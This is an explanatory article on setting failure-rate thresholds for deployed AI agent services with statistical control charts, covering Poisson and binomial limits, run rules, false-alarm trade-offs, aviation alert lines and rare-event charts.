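# Setting tolerance thresholds for the failure rates of deployed AI systems from statistical variation

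## What does a tolerance threshold for failures mean?

A tolerance threshold is the count, rate or probability of failure at which a system's operator takes action, such as investigating, returning to an earlier version or shutting the system down. Any AI system in heavy use fails now and then. An operator that investigated every small rise in failures would spend much of its time investigating random variation, but without a threshold it could overlook a real deterioration for months.

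The statistical side of the problem is about a century old. *Process or Product Monitoring and Control*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories sketched a modern control chart in a memorandum of May 16, 1924. A control chart plots a measure of quality over time, with limits based on past records. A point outside the limits prompts a search for a cause.

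### Failures, exposure and rates

A hypothetical service has AI agents that complete 200,000 tasks a week, such as booking a trip or fixing a software bug. The operator has records from 25 weeks that it believes were normal, and it uses these weeks as its baseline. The baseline contains 5 million tasks, 100 ordinary failures and, counted separately, 5 severe ones.

A failure here is a counted event that meets a written definition of unacceptable behaviour or outcome. If an agent deletes the wrong file and nobody notices, the deletion isn't counted. Exposure is the amount of use in which failures could occur, and the failure rate is failures divided by exposure. The baseline rate for ordinary failures is 100 failures in 5,000,000 tasks, or 20 per million, which averages 4 a week. For severe failures it is 1 per million tasks, which averages one every five weeks.

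The failure rate depends heavily on the denominator. If users bring their tasks in conversations of five tasks each, the same 100 failures come to 100 per million conversations. Suppose also that only one task in ten is consequential, meaning that it lets the agent change something, for example by sending a message or making a payment. If all 100 failures happened in those tasks, the rate is 200 per million consequential tasks.

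All of these figures are correct, but they change differently when usage shifts. If the share of consequential tasks grows from a tenth to a fifth, the failure rate per task doubles to 40 per million even though the agents are no worse at any task, while the rate per consequential task stays at 200 per million. To tell whether its agents have got worse, an operator should therefore divide by roughly the number of opportunities for failure and keep the same denominator from week to week.

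Some organisations cannot calculate a failure rate because they count failures but not the total number of items or tasks. *Some Statistical Logic in the Management of Quality* (Deming, 1971) describes a factory that recorded how many defective items each worker produced in a month but not how many items the worker made. An average would not have helped, because some of the workers moved in and out of the job. An AI company with an incident log but no matching task count has the same problem. If it records four incidents one week and eight the next, the increase could mean that the failure rate doubled or that the system handled twice as many tasks.

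### Why the count varies when nothing has changed

Suppose each of the week's 200,000 tasks fails with probability 0.00002, and one failure doesn't change the probability of another. The number of failures in a week then follows a binomial distribution. With n tasks and failure probability p, its mean is np and its variance is np(1 − p). Here the mean is 4 and the variance is 3.9999, so the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is almost exactly 2.

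When n is very large and p very small, the Poisson distribution gives practically the same answers and needs only the mean. For a mean of 4, the probability of exactly k failures in a week is

P(k) = e⁻⁴ × 4ᵏ / k!

The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so a count with a mean of 4 has a standard deviation of 2. *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts* (Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall, 2023) explains that the limits come from the binomial distribution in the standard chart for proportions and from the Poisson distribution in the standard charts for counts.

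A standard deviation of 2 is large relative to a mean of 4. About 80 percent of weeks will have between 2 and 6 failures. Roughly one week in eleven will have none or one, and one in twenty will have eight or more. Over 25 weeks, the chance of at least one week with eight or more is 73 percent. Even if the service doesn't change, it will have two or three such weeks a year, so a manager who sees the count double from 4 to 8 may be seeing only random variation.

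Larger counts vary less relative to their mean. A service with a mean of 400 failures a week has a standard deviation of 20, only 5 percent of the mean, so a doubling is very unlikely to be due to chance.

### Ordinary variation and assignable causes

Shewhart (1931), in *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*, began with the example of handwriting. If someone writes the letter *a* several times and tries to make every one alike, the letters will still differ because of the paper, the pencil and many other influences that nobody could list in full. Yet one person's letters stay within a range that distinguishes them from another person's. Shewhart called a phenomenon controlled when past experience lets us predict, at least within limits, how it will vary in future.

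He separated variation due to chance causes from variation due to assignable causes. Chance causes form a constant system and produce the ordinary scatter. Assignable causes lie outside that system, and an engineer can find and remove them. For the agent service, the ordinary scatter comes from the mix of requests and the randomness in the model's output. A faulty release or a broken connection to a payment system would be an assignable cause.

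Shewhart used "chance" for any unknown cause, so an event attributed to chance can still have a cause. An engineer may well be able to explain each of the four failures in a typical week, but that doesn't make the number of failures unusual.

One of Shewhart's tables shows why the rate alone cannot separate the two kinds of variation. It lists monthly inspections of two types of telephone apparatus, both with yearly average defect rates of about 1 percent. In October, 13 of 465 inspected items of type A were defective, and in November, 3 of 107 items of type B were, which is 2.8 percent in each case. The type A result fell outside its limits but the type B result did not, because the defective fraction varies much more among samples of 107 than among samples of 465.

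Shewhart thought that only practical experience, not theory, could justify such limits, and he offered some evidence. For about thirty telephone items, engineers looked for causes whenever the monthly fraction defective crossed a limit. Between 1923–24 and the latter part of 1926, the degree of control rose from 68 to 84 percent, and the average share of defective items fell from 1.4 to 0.8 percent. He conceded that this evidence showed only that points outside the limits led to removable causes, not that points inside had none.

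Shewhart supported the distinction with cases such as a test of 204 samples of a new insulating material. Several averages lay outside the limits, and researchers found and eliminated a number of causes. The next series lay wholly inside the limits, and considerable further work found no more causes. Shewhart, who invented the method, reported only a few cases, all from one company and without a comparison group. They make the distinction credible as a working rule, and he did not expect it to be infallible.

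Deming called the two sources special and common causes, and used the distinction to decide who should act. A worker can correct a special cause, but only management can reduce common causes, because they are faults of the system. In the agent service, the engineer on duty can withdraw a faulty release. Nobody on duty can reduce the usual four failures a week to two, because that would take a better model, different instructions or narrower permissions.

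### Learning from the baseline, then monitoring

Operators use control charts in two main phases. In Phase I, they check whether the baseline resembles the output of a single, unchanged process. The operator of the agent service would plot its 25 weekly counts and investigate any that stood out. If it traced one week's excess failures to a broken connection and fixed the connection, it would remove that week's failures and tasks from the baseline and recalculate the limits. In Phase II, it would compare each new week with the resulting limits.

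Zwetsloot and colleagues caution against removing unusual values too freely, because losing valid data biases the estimates. An operator that dropped its worst weeks just because they were bad would set its limit too low and get false alarms later. They also add a Phase 0, for choosing what to measure and checking data quality, and a Phase III, for regularly checking whether the old baseline still fits.

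NIST describes a point outside the limits in Phase II as rejecting the assumption that the current data come from the same population as the data used to set the limits. Such a point does not show whether any change is harmful.

### Limits, ceilings, targets and tolerance intervals

Four quantities can look like "the acceptable number of failures". The table gives each one's value for the agent service's ordinary failures. The ceiling and the target range are invented, because they can't be derived from any record of failures.

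| Quantity | What it rests on | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Control limit | Variation in the baseline | 10 failures in a week |
| Ceiling | A judgement about harm | 30 per million tasks, an average of 6 a week |
| Target range | The operator's aim | 0 to 15 per million tasks, an average of at most 3 a week |
| Statistical tolerance interval | Variation in the baseline, plus uncertainty about its mean | 0 to 9 failures a week, for at least 95 percent of future weeks, with 95 percent confidence |

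A control limit is a bound that an unchanged process should seldom cross. The value of 10 comes from a common convention, the mean plus three standard deviations. The ceiling is the highest failure rate the operator judges acceptable given the harm failures do, regardless of the system's past record. The target range is where the operator wants the rate to be, which here is below the past average of 20 per million.

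A statistical tolerance interval contains a stated share of future values with a stated confidence. Despite its name, it involves no judgement about what anyone should tolerate. In the example, the baseline is 100 failures in 25 weeks, an average of 4 a week, and the upper 95 percent confidence bound on the true mean is 4.7 a week. A Poisson distribution with a mean of 4.7 puts just under 95 percent of weeks at 8 or fewer failures and about 98 percent at 9 or fewer, so 9 is the smallest number that covers the required share. The interval holds only while the rate stays constant and the failures remain independent.

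A tolerance threshold may rest on a control limit, a ceiling or both, and operators can easily confuse the two. The ceiling applies to the underlying failure rate, and a single week's count is weak evidence of that rate. Seven failures in a week come to 35 per million tasks, which is above the ceiling of 30, but a service whose true rate is still 20 per million will have seven or more failures in one week out of nine.

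A stable process can also have an intolerable failure rate. A second operator with the same record might run agents that move money for customers and set its ceiling at 5 per million. Its weekly counts would stay within their control limits while the rate ran at four times that ceiling. "In control" only means predictable in a statistical sense, according to NIST's *What to do if "In Control" but Unacceptable?* Deming gave the example of 20 production workers whose output formed a stable process with 2 percent defective. The workers could do no better, so management could only change the system or accept 2 percent indefinitely.

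A failure rate can also change and still be within tolerance. If the agent service took on harder tasks, its rate might settle at 25 per million, which is under the ceiling of 30. *Control Limits and Specifications*, a guide from the software vendor SPC for Excel, calls the equivalent state in manufacturing the "brink of chaos", where the process is out of statistical control but the product still meets its specification.

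Specialists differ on how much such a change matters. Deming wanted any special cause removed where someone could find it, even if it had not yet caused defects, because it might return stronger. Zwetsloot and colleagues criticise research that assumes operators should detect every change, however small, as fast as possible, and they recommend wider limits where a process performs well within its requirements. For the agent service, the answer would depend largely on whether the operator knew why the rate had moved. A rise that follows a decision to accept harder tasks is less worrying than an unexplained rise of the same size.

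### False alarms, missed changes and average run length

Any threshold on a count that varies by chance will sometimes lead to the wrong decision. The count can exceed the threshold when the failure rate has not changed (a false alarm), or stay below it when the rate has changed (a missed change).

The usual summary of a control chart's performance is its average run length, the mean number of observations before it signals. If the observations are independent and the probability of a false alarm at each one is α, the average run length of an unchanged process is 1/α. If β is the probability of missing a change at each observation, the average run length after the change is 1/(1 − β). *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*, an online guide to statistical process control, gives the standard example of normally distributed data, where a point falls outside three-standard-deviation limits with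 probability 0.0027, or one false alarm in about 370 points.

The agent service has small Poisson counts, so its figures differ. The next table gives the average number of weeks before a signal for four possible thresholds.

| Operator acts when the weekly count reaches | Rate still 20 per million (false alarm) | Rate has risen to 30 per million | Rate has doubled to 40 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
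| 8 | 20 weeks | 3.9 weeks | 1.8 weeks |
| 9 | 47 weeks | 6.5 weeks | 2.5 weeks |
| 10 | 123 weeks | 11.9 weeks | 3.5 weeks |
| 11 | 352 weeks | 23.5 weeks | 5.4 weeks |

The bottom row is the control limit from the previous table, since 11 is the first count above 10. Acting at 11 produces a false alarm about once in seven years, but a rate that has risen to the operator's ceiling will go unnoticed for more than five months. Acting at 8 shortens the delay to about four weeks but produces two or three false alarms a year. These figures are averages, and single runs vary widely. Even with the threshold at 11, the chance of a false alarm within the first year is about 14 percent.

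An operator cannot reduce both false alarms and missed changes by moving the threshold. In an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on control charts, the false-alarm probability sets the limits, and the probability of missing a change then depends on that probability and the sample size. Counting failures over four weeks instead of one gives a larger sample, but the operator then waits four weeks for each reading.

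Zwetsloot and colleagues report that most research uses an average run length of 200 or 370 observations for an unchanged process, and they advise practitioners to choose their own figure based on the costs of false and missed alarms. A run length counted in observations is hard to interpret until it is converted into time. For example, a study they cite of mosquito counts related to dengue fever allowed one false signal in ten years on average, which meant 10 observations for yearly data and 120 for monthly data.

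### Two readings of "the rate is below 2 per million"

Suppose the operator wants to claim that the rate of severe failures is below 2 per million tasks. It has seen 5 severe failures in 5 million tasks, or 1 per million. Whether this is enough evidence for the claim depends partly on how one interprets probability.

A frequentist treats the rate as a fixed but unknown number, so the statement is either true or false. Probability describes how often a method would mislead the operator over many repetitions. The frequentist therefore asks how often a service with a true rate of 2 per million would produce a record this good. Such a service would average 10 severe failures in 5 million tasks, and it would have 5 or fewer 6.7 percent of the time. That is slightly above the customary 5 percent cutoff, so the operator cannot yet rule out a rate of 2 per million, although its record gives no reason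 to think the rate is that high.

A Bayesian assigns a probability to the statement itself. This requires a prior, which is a probability distribution for the rate before seeing the data. Updating the prior on the 5 failures in 5 million tasks gives a posterior distribution. If the prior treats all rates as equally plausible, the posterior probability that the rate is below 2 per million is 93.3 percent. A Bayesian who had seen similar agents do much worse would start from a different prior and get a lower probability.

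The two percentages add up to 100 because of that particular prior. The frequentist's 6.7 percent is the chance of so few failures if the rate were 2 per million, but because of this sum it is often misread as the chance that the rate is 2 per million or more.

### Missing standards for AI monitoring

People who monitor AI systems have little agreed guidance on any of this. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reviews the field for NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, drawing on 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025. One workshop was for specialists from federal agencies, one was for outside specialists, and a larger one had 157 attendees from universities, industry and elsewhere.

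The review lists the lack of trusted guidelines or standards for monitoring methods and tools as a gap that affects every kind of monitoring. Attendees asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and said "deviation thresholds" were needed to trigger a review or a correction. One found it unclear what the plan was after a monitor detected an anomaly. Another called measuring and recording uncertainty in monitoring "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored".

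These are opinions, which two reviewers sorted into themes. The organisers made no recordings, so the quotations come from notes and are only nearly verbatim. Nobody counted how many operators work without a baseline or report failure rates without a margin of error, so the review cannot show how common either practice is. The literature search covered only papers released by June 2025.

The review also cites a suggestion by Kemell and colleagues that useful methods may already exist in research "that is simply framed differently". Rao and colleagues infer that people in the field may be overlooking work on monitoring from outside AI. Shewhart's charts are an obvious candidate, since factories have used them for nearly a hundred years and hospitals later adopted them.

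## How are control limits calculated from past failures?

The usual control limits are three standard deviations from the baseline mean. Quality engineers call them three-sigma limits because they write "sigma" for the standard deviation. There are three standard charts for failures. A c chart plots the number of failures in each period, a u chart plots failures per unit of exposure, and a p chart plots the proportion of items that failed.

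### Counts: the c chart

A c chart suits a service with the same exposure in every period, such as the agent service with its 200,000 tasks a week. If the weekly counts follow a Poisson distribution with mean μ, their standard deviation is √μ. Iowa State University's *IE 361 Module 30* (2015) derives the limits from this property:

Upper limit = μ + 3√μ

Lower limit = μ − 3√μ

The baseline gives μ = 4, so the upper limit is 4 + 3 × 2 = 10 and the lower limit is −2. A count can't be negative, so the chart has no lower limit, and a week without any failures gives no signal. Such a week happens by chance about once a year. The lower limit is above zero only when μ is more than 9.

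The chart signals when a week's count reaches 11, the first count above the limit. The probability of this in any given week is 0.0028 if the service is unchanged and 0.184 if its failure rate has doubled. Dividing 1 by each probability gives the average run lengths in the earlier table, about 350 weeks and 5.4 weeks.

An operator should decide in advance whether a count of exactly 10 is a signal, because treating it as a signal nearly triples the false alarm rate.

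### Changing exposure: the u chart

Few services handle the same number of tasks every week. A u chart allows for this by plotting the rate and recalculating the limits for each period's exposure. If λ is the baseline rate per million tasks and k is the week's exposure in millions, the week's count has mean kλ and standard deviation √(kλ). Dividing both by k gives a rate with mean λ and standard deviation √(λ/k), so the limits are

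λ ± 3√(λ/k)

The multiplier of 3 is a convention that the user can change. JMP's *Control Limits for U Charts and C Charts* (2021), a help page for a statistics program, lists it as the default setting. For the agent service, λ is 20 per million, which gives the following upper limits.

| Tasks in the week | Expected failures | Upper limit per million tasks | Upper limit as a count |
|---|---|---|---|
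| 100,000 | 2 | 62.4 | 6.2 |
| 200,000 | 4 | 50.0 | 10.0 |
| 400,000 | 8 | 41.2 | 16.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 33.4 | 33.4 |

Nine failures in 200,000 tasks and 18 failures in 400,000 tasks are both rates of 45 per million, but only the second result is outside its limit. Shewhart's larger sample of telephone apparatus was also outside its limit.

If the number of tasks varied from week to week during the baseline, the operator should calculate λ by dividing the total number of failures by the total number of tasks. Averaging the weekly rates would give a quiet week the same weight as a busy one.

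### Proportions: the p chart

A p chart treats each task as either failed or not failed. If a proportion p of tasks fail in the baseline and the week has n tasks, the binomial distribution gives the limits

p ± 3√(p(1 − p)/n)

For the ordinary failures, p is 0.00002 and n is 200,000, so the upper limit is 0.00005, or 50 per million. This matches the u chart's limit because 1 − p is almost exactly 1.

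The p chart and the u chart give different limits when failures are common. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 tasks a week and normally find that 30 percent need some correction. The p chart has limits of 25.7 and 34.3 percent, while a u chart would have limits of 24.8 and 35.2 percent, which are too wide. But a p chart can count each task as only one failure. If an agent sends three wrong messages during one task and the operator counts them as three failures, the operator needs a u chart and should expect more variation than the Poisson distribution allows.

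### Exact probability limits

Macmillan, in a statistics textbook, applies three-sigma limits to proportions when the normal distribution approximates the binomial well. The agent service doesn't meet that condition, because its distribution, with a mean of 4 and a floor at zero, is clearly skewed. An alternative is to choose an acceptable probability of a false alarm and look up the matching count in the Poisson distribution.

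A normal distribution puts 0.00135 of its values above the upper three-sigma limit. If weekly failures follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 4, the probability of 11 or more failures in a week is 0.0028, and the probability of 12 or more is 0.0009. An operator that wants a false alarm probability of at most 0.00135 per week must therefore act only when a week has at least 12 failures. It would then have a false alarm about once in 21 years, but would take 8.9 weeks on average to notice a doubled failure rate.

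The difference between three-sigma and exact limits matters more for detecting improvements. If the operator counts failures over three weeks, the mean is 12, which is high enough for a lower limit to exist. Three-sigma limits would signal at 23 or more failures, which has a 0.3 percent chance of happening in an unchanged service, and at 1 or fewer, which has a 0.008 percent chance. An exact lower limit with a false-alarm probability of at most 0.00135 would signal at 2 or fewer. If the failure rate halved, the three-sigma limit would take an average of 58 three-week periods to signal, compared with 16 for the exact limit.

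Zwetsloot and colleagues therefore advise setting limits at percentiles of the actual distribution when it is far from normal. They warn that symmetric limits on skewed data can make a chart more likely to signal when nothing has changed than after some real changes. For example, if the failure rate halves, the weekly c chart signals less often than before because a count of 11 becomes almost impossible.

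### Run rules

A limit on single weeks is slow to reveal a moderate rise. Run rules add signals for unusual sequences of points. The best-known set comes from the Western Electric Company's handbook of 1956, which looks for any of these patterns:

- one point more than three standard deviations from the mean
- two of three successive points more than two standard deviations from the mean, on the same side
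- four of five successive points more than one standard deviation from the mean, on the same side
- eight successive points on the same side of the mean.

Each rule adds its own false alarms. With independent, normally distributed data, the first rule gives a false alarm about once every 370 points. The last rule is like tossing a fair coin until eight identical results come up in a row, which takes 255 tosses on average. Together, these two rules give a false alarm about every 150 points, and adding the other two rules makes false alarms even more frequent.

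The next table shows the effect on the agent service, measured as the average number of weeks before a signal. It covers only increases. The counts of 7, 9 and 11 are the first whole numbers above the lines at one, two and three standard deviations.

| The operator acts after | Rate still 20 per million | Rate has risen to 30 per million | Rate has doubled to 40 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 or more failures in a week | 352 | 23.5 | 5.4 |
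| The same, or 9 or more in two of three successive weeks | 286 | 16.3 | 4.1 |
| 11 or more in a week, 9 or more in two successive weeks, or 7 or more in three successive weeks | 236 | 12.9 | 3.7 |
| 10 or more failures in a week | 123 | 11.9 | 3.5 |

The third set of rules is almost as fast as acting at 10 and gives about half as many false alarms. Run rules can therefore be worthwhile if the operator chooses them before monitoring begins, because an engineer who looks for any odd pattern after the fact will nearly always find one. Zwetsloot and colleagues note that the Western Electric rules remain common in practice, although Antzoulakos and Rakitzis have since proposed more efficient ones.

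### The dispute over three-sigma limits

Specialists disagree about whether it is proper to say that a control chart gives "one false alarm in 350 weeks". William Woodall, a statistician who reviewed the field's controversies in 2000, described them as "frequent and often very intense". One was about how control charts relate to hypothesis tests.

Teaching material often presents the limits as probability statements, such as the earlier figure of one false alarm in 370 points. An online textbook from eCampusOntario derives p chart limits from the rule that 99.7 percent of sample proportions fall within three standard deviations of the mean.

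Shewhart didn't derive the number 3 from a probability. He called it an acceptable economic value because it kept down the combined cost of false alarms and missed changes. Zwetsloot and colleagues point to his use of Chebyshev's inequality, which guarantees that at most about 11 percent of observations from a stable process fall outside three-sigma limits, whatever their distribution. For the agent service, that means at most one false alarm every nine weeks on average, a bound too loose to be of much use in planning. In 1939 Shewhart also gave the probability of falling outside the limits as 0.003 for uncorrelated normal data, so his work can be cited both for and against basing the limits on a normal distribution.

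Deming opposed attaching a probability to a false signal because no real process is perfectly steady. Donald Wheeler, a statistician Deming mentored, explains in Quality Digest (2015) why he doesn't teach probability limits, although they have had supporters since 1935. In *Shewhart and the Probability Approach*, Wheeler and Neave (2015) accept that probability models help explain why the charts work, but they consider the charts' success in practice to be the real justification for them.

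To calculate a false-alarm probability, the operator must assume a stable process with a known distribution, but it often draws the chart to find out whether the process is stable. A wrong assumption can also make false alarms much more frequent. In *Control Charts for Poisson Counts based on the Stein-Chen Identity*, Weiß (2023) simulated a chart of weighted averages of recent counts, designed to run for an average of about 370 observations before a false alarm. When the mean was still 5 but the variance was two-thirds larger than a Poisson distribution allows, that average fell to about 90.

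Zwetsloot and colleagues, who include Woodall, concede part of this. They consider the normal distribution inappropriate for the first analysis of a baseline, but sometimes useful afterwards for comparing how charts perform. They also report Wheeler's argument that three-sigma limits suit non-normal data because nearly all observations from a stable process fall inside them. They reply that his argument ignores how well the chart detects changes.

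The two sides would set almost the same limit for the agent service, 10 or 11. They disagree mainly about what the operator may promise. The figure of 350 weeks is useful for comparing a threshold of 11 with one of 10 or 12, and an operator would struggle to choose between them without a calculation like this. It is much less reliable as a forecast of how often engineers will waste a day on a false alarm.

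Wheeler also advised plotting counts and proportions on an individuals chart, which takes its limits from the differences between successive observations. The operator averages the absolute changes from week to week, multiplies the result by 2.66, and adds it to the mean to get the upper limit. This method doesn't assume a Poisson distribution. Zwetsloot and colleagues say the chart works well if the variation between periods reflects only common causes and sampling error.

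### Alert lines in civil aviation

Civil aviation also calculates limits from the observed scatter. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets out a procedure in the third edition of ICAO's *Safety Management Manual (SMM)*, from 2013. An airline takes the monthly incident rates of the preceding year, calculates their mean and standard deviation, and draws three alert lines for the current year at one, two and three standard deviations above the mean. An alert occurs if

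- any single point is above the third line
- two consecutive points are above the second line, or
- three consecutive points are above the first line.

These rules are in the third row of the run-rules table, although that table uses the Poisson standard deviation. They are stricter than the Western Electric rules about the order of the points, since one good month interrupts a run. After an alert, ICAO expects the airline to look for the root cause and take any necessary action. The airline recalculates the lines each year, so they change with its record.

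Limits based on observed scatter allow for variation that the Poisson distribution leaves out, but a disturbed baseline makes them loose. Suppose the agent service averaged 2 failures a week in one half of its baseline and 6 in the other half because of a faulty release. The mean is still 4, but the expected standard deviation of the weekly counts rises from 2 to 2.8, and the third alert line from 10 to about 12.5. The fourth edition of ICAO's *Safety Management Manual (SMM)*, from 2018, acknowledges that a more volatile history usually gives a "more generous" trigger. According to Quality Digest, Shewhart solved this by measuring the variation within small subgroups of the data, so that a shift between subgroups doesn't widen the limits.

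The third edition includes sample data for a fictional Alpha Airline, which had 10 reportable incidents in about 47,000 flight hours in the preceding year. The mean was 0.21 incidents per 1,000 hours, and the alert lines were 0.39, 0.56 and 0.73. The following March, two incidents in 3,482 hours gave a rate of 0.57, just above the second line, but April had no incidents, so there was no alert.

Three incidents in a typical month would have crossed the third line. If nothing has changed and incidents follow a Poisson distribution, the airline should expect 0.83 incidents a month and will have three or more in 5 percent of months. The chance of at least one such false alert in a year is close to 50 percent. The lines are low partly because the rates varied less in the preceding year than they usually would by chance. A u chart would have an upper limit of about 0.91, and it would take four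 incidents in a month to cross it, which happens in about 1 percent of months if nothing has changed.

The third edition describes an alert as an "abnormal/unacceptable trend", although limits calculated only from past rates can't show that a rate is unacceptable. The fourth edition is more careful. It says a triggered indicator is a sign that the activity has moved beyond a set limit, which doesn't necessarily indicate failure.

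The manual sets targets separately from alerts. A target is a planned improvement, for example an average rate 5 percent below the preceding year's. In a more ambitious example from the fourth edition, an organisation aims to halve its rate of runway excursions (aircraft leaving the runway) between 2018 and 2022.

An operator can often meet a small reduction target by luck. With the same flight hours, Alpha Airline would meet a 5 percent target by having nine incidents instead of ten. If its true rate stayed at ten a year, it would have nine or fewer in 46 percent of years. The agent service has more failures, about 208 a year, but even if its true rate stayed the same, its count would fall by at least 5 percent from the preceding year about 30 percent of the time.

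Annex 19, ICAO's standards for safety management, does not require a trigger for every indicator, and ICAO repeats this in its online guidance. According to the fourth edition, triggers work best with ample data. They were designed for purely technical systems, such as aircraft engines, and are arguably less relevant where people interact with the technology. An agent service has plenty of data, but its failures also depend on what its users ask for.

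### What four data points can support

ICAO's guide *Alert levels calculation* uses the example of four yearly rates of 3.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 2.5. The mean is 3.0. Each rate differs from it by 0.5, so each squared difference is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √0.25 = 0.5. The alert lines for the fifth year are one, two and three standard deviations above the mean, at 3.5, 4.0 and 4.5.

The arithmetic is right, but four values are very weak evidence of how much a rate varies. ICAO divides the sum of squared differences by the number of values, N, which is correct for a complete population. Statisticians normally divide by N − 1 when a few years are used as a sample of how the process behaves. Dividing by N − 1 here gives a standard deviation of 0.58 and a third line of 4.7.

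The uncertainty is much larger than that correction. If yearly rates are independent and normally distributed, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.33 to 2.2. Even if the true mean were exactly 3.0, the correct position for the third line could be anywhere from 4.0 to 9.5.

This uncertainty makes false alarms more frequent. If the mean and standard deviation are known, a normally distributed observation exceeds the third line with probability 0.00135. If both are estimated from N past values by ICAO's formula, the probability is that of a Student's t variable with N − 1 degrees of freedom exceeding 3√((N − 1)/(N + 1)). For N = 4 this is 5.1 percent, so an unchanged process would cross the line about once in 20 years instead of once in 740. The probability falls to 0.9 percent with 12 values and 0.4 percent with 25.

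The example also doesn't give the amount of flying behind each of the four rates. ICAO's accompanying chart shows accidents per million departures. If the example uses the same unit, a u chart would give the same lines only for a country with about 12 million departures a year. With 2 million departures, the Poisson standard deviation would be 1.2 and the upper limit 6.7. A rate above 4.5 would then mean ten or more accidents in a year when the average is six, and chance alone would produce that about once in 12 years.

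Four yearly failure rates are enough to set a provisional limit for discussion, but not to estimate how rarely the rate should cross it. An operator with so short a record would do better to work from the underlying failure counts and exposures.

### Error in the estimated baseline

The agent service has much more data, with 100 failures over 25 weeks, but its mean is still an estimate. An exact 95 percent confidence interval gives the range of true means consistent with that count, which is 81.4 to 121.6 failures per 25 weeks. If the true mean were 81.4, there would be a 2.5 percent chance of 100 or more failures, and if it were 121.6, there would be a 2.5 percent chance of 100 or fewer. Dividing by 25 gives a range of about 3.3 to 4.9 failures a week.

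The operator would set its limit at 10 in any case, because it knows only the estimate of 4. The table shows the results it would actually get.

| True mean per week | Average weeks between false alarms | Average weeks to detect a doubled rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 (lower end) | about 1,750 | 15 |
| 4.0 (the estimate) | 352 | 5.4 |
| 4.9 (upper end) | 88 | 3 |

An operator that by chance saw fewer failures than expected during the baseline could get four times as many false alarms as it planned for. One that saw more than expected would get almost no false alarms, but would take nearly three times as long to notice that its failure rate had doubled.

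A longer baseline makes the estimate more precise, but only slowly. With 400 failures in 100 weeks, the interval is still 3.6 to 4.4 a week, and the time between false alarms could be from about 170 to 750 weeks. Zwetsloot and colleagues conclude that a chart generally needs an impractically large baseline to perform like one whose parameters are known. A two-year baseline would also be hard to justify for an AI service that changes every few months.

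### Limits with guaranteed performance

Some statisticians design charts for guaranteed in-control performance, meaning that the false-alarm rate will stay at or below the promised level for a stated share of possible baselines, such as 90 percent. A simple way to do this for the agent service is to calculate the limit from a cautious estimate of the mean.

If a service had 100 failures in 25 weeks, the one-sided 90 percent upper confidence bound on its mean is 4.56 failures a week. A service with this mean has 11 or more failures in 0.7 percent of weeks, which is too often for an operator that wants no more than one false alarm in 350 weeks. It has 12 or more in 0.27 percent of weeks, or about once in 370, so the operator should act at 12 instead of 11.

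The guarantee makes the chart slower to detect real increases. If the true mean is 4, a doubled rate now takes 8.9 weeks to detect instead of 5.4, and a rise to the ceiling of 30 per million takes about 50 weeks instead of 23.5. Whether the guarantee is worth the delay depends on the consequences of a false alarm. It probably isn't worth it for an operator that only has to read some logs after an alarm.

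For more complicated charts, a confidence bound on one number isn't enough, so statisticians often use the bootstrap. They draw many artificial baselines from the real one by sampling with replacement, and recalculate the results each time to measure how much they vary. *Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts* (Wu and Apley, 2026) applies the bootstrap to charts that monitor whether a predictive model still fits new data. An outer loop resamples the training data to represent uncertainty about the baseline, and an inner loop represents the variation in future observations.

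An earlier method set aside part of the data to calculate the limit, and for a false-alarm rate of 0.001 it had to set aside far more than 1,000 observations. Wu and Apley's procedure uses all the data for both the model and the limit. They found that an ordinary nested bootstrap considerably underestimates the variation, so they added a correction. They aim for an accurate false-alarm rate, which is weaker than a guarantee that holds for 90 percent of baselines. The procedure assumes that the baseline observations are independent and come from one unchanging distribution.

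## What goes wrong when failures are very rare?

The agent service's 25-week baseline also includes 5 severe failures, an average of 0.2 a week. The c chart formula gives an upper limit of 0.2 + 3√0.2 = 1.54, so the chart signals whenever a week has two or more severe failures.

If the weekly counts followed a normal distribution, an unchanged service would cross the limit in 0.135 percent of weeks. With a Poisson distribution, the probability of two or more severe failures is

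1 − e^(−0.2) × (1 + 0.2) = 0.0175

That is 13 times as high, or a false alarm about every 57 weeks. The normal approximation fails because the counts are far from bell-shaped. About 82 percent of weeks have no severe failure and 16 percent have one. A normal curve with the same mean and standard deviation would put a third of weeks below zero failures.

The chart is also slow to detect a real increase. If the rate of severe failures doubles to 0.4 a week, the probability of a signal rises to 0.062 a week, so the operator waits about 16 weeks on average for one. Acting at three failures instead of two would cut false alarms to one in 871 weeks (nearly 17 years), but a doubled rate would then go unnoticed for an average of 126 weeks. The operator can't set a threshold between the two, because failures are counted in whole numbers.

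Like the c chart for ordinary failures, this chart has no lower limit, so it can't show an improvement. Most weeks have no severe failures whether or not the rate has fallen: 82 percent of weeks have none at the baseline rate, and 90 percent have none if the rate halves. To get a three-sigma lower limit above zero, the operator would have to count severe failures over periods of more than 45 weeks.

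### Charts of the exposure between failures

Weekly counts also discard information. A severe failure on Sunday evening and another on Monday morning are counted in different weeks, although they are only hours apart. An operator can avoid this by recording how many tasks the service completes between severe failures.

A g chart plots these gaps as whole numbers of tasks. If each task fails with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of exactly x successful tasks before the next failure is p(1 − p)ˣ. This is the geometric distribution, which gives the chart its name. *A note on the g and h control charts* (2021) cites several papers that J. C. Benneyan wrote around 2000 about using g charts for infrequent adverse events in health care.

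A t chart plots gaps on a continuous scale such as hours or miles, usually with the exponential distribution. When p is as small as one in a million, the two distributions give practically the same answers. If λ is the failure rate per million tasks, the probability that the next failure comes within x million tasks is

1 − e^(−λx)

Three-sigma limits work badly here too. The standard deviation of an exponential gap equals its mean, so for severe failures both are 1 million tasks. The lower limit is therefore negative and the upper limit is 4 million. A higher failure rate makes the gaps shorter, but a gap can't fall below a negative limit, so the chart could never show a deterioration. Even with an unchanged failure rate, 1.8 percent of gaps would exceed the upper limit and wrongly suggest an improvement.

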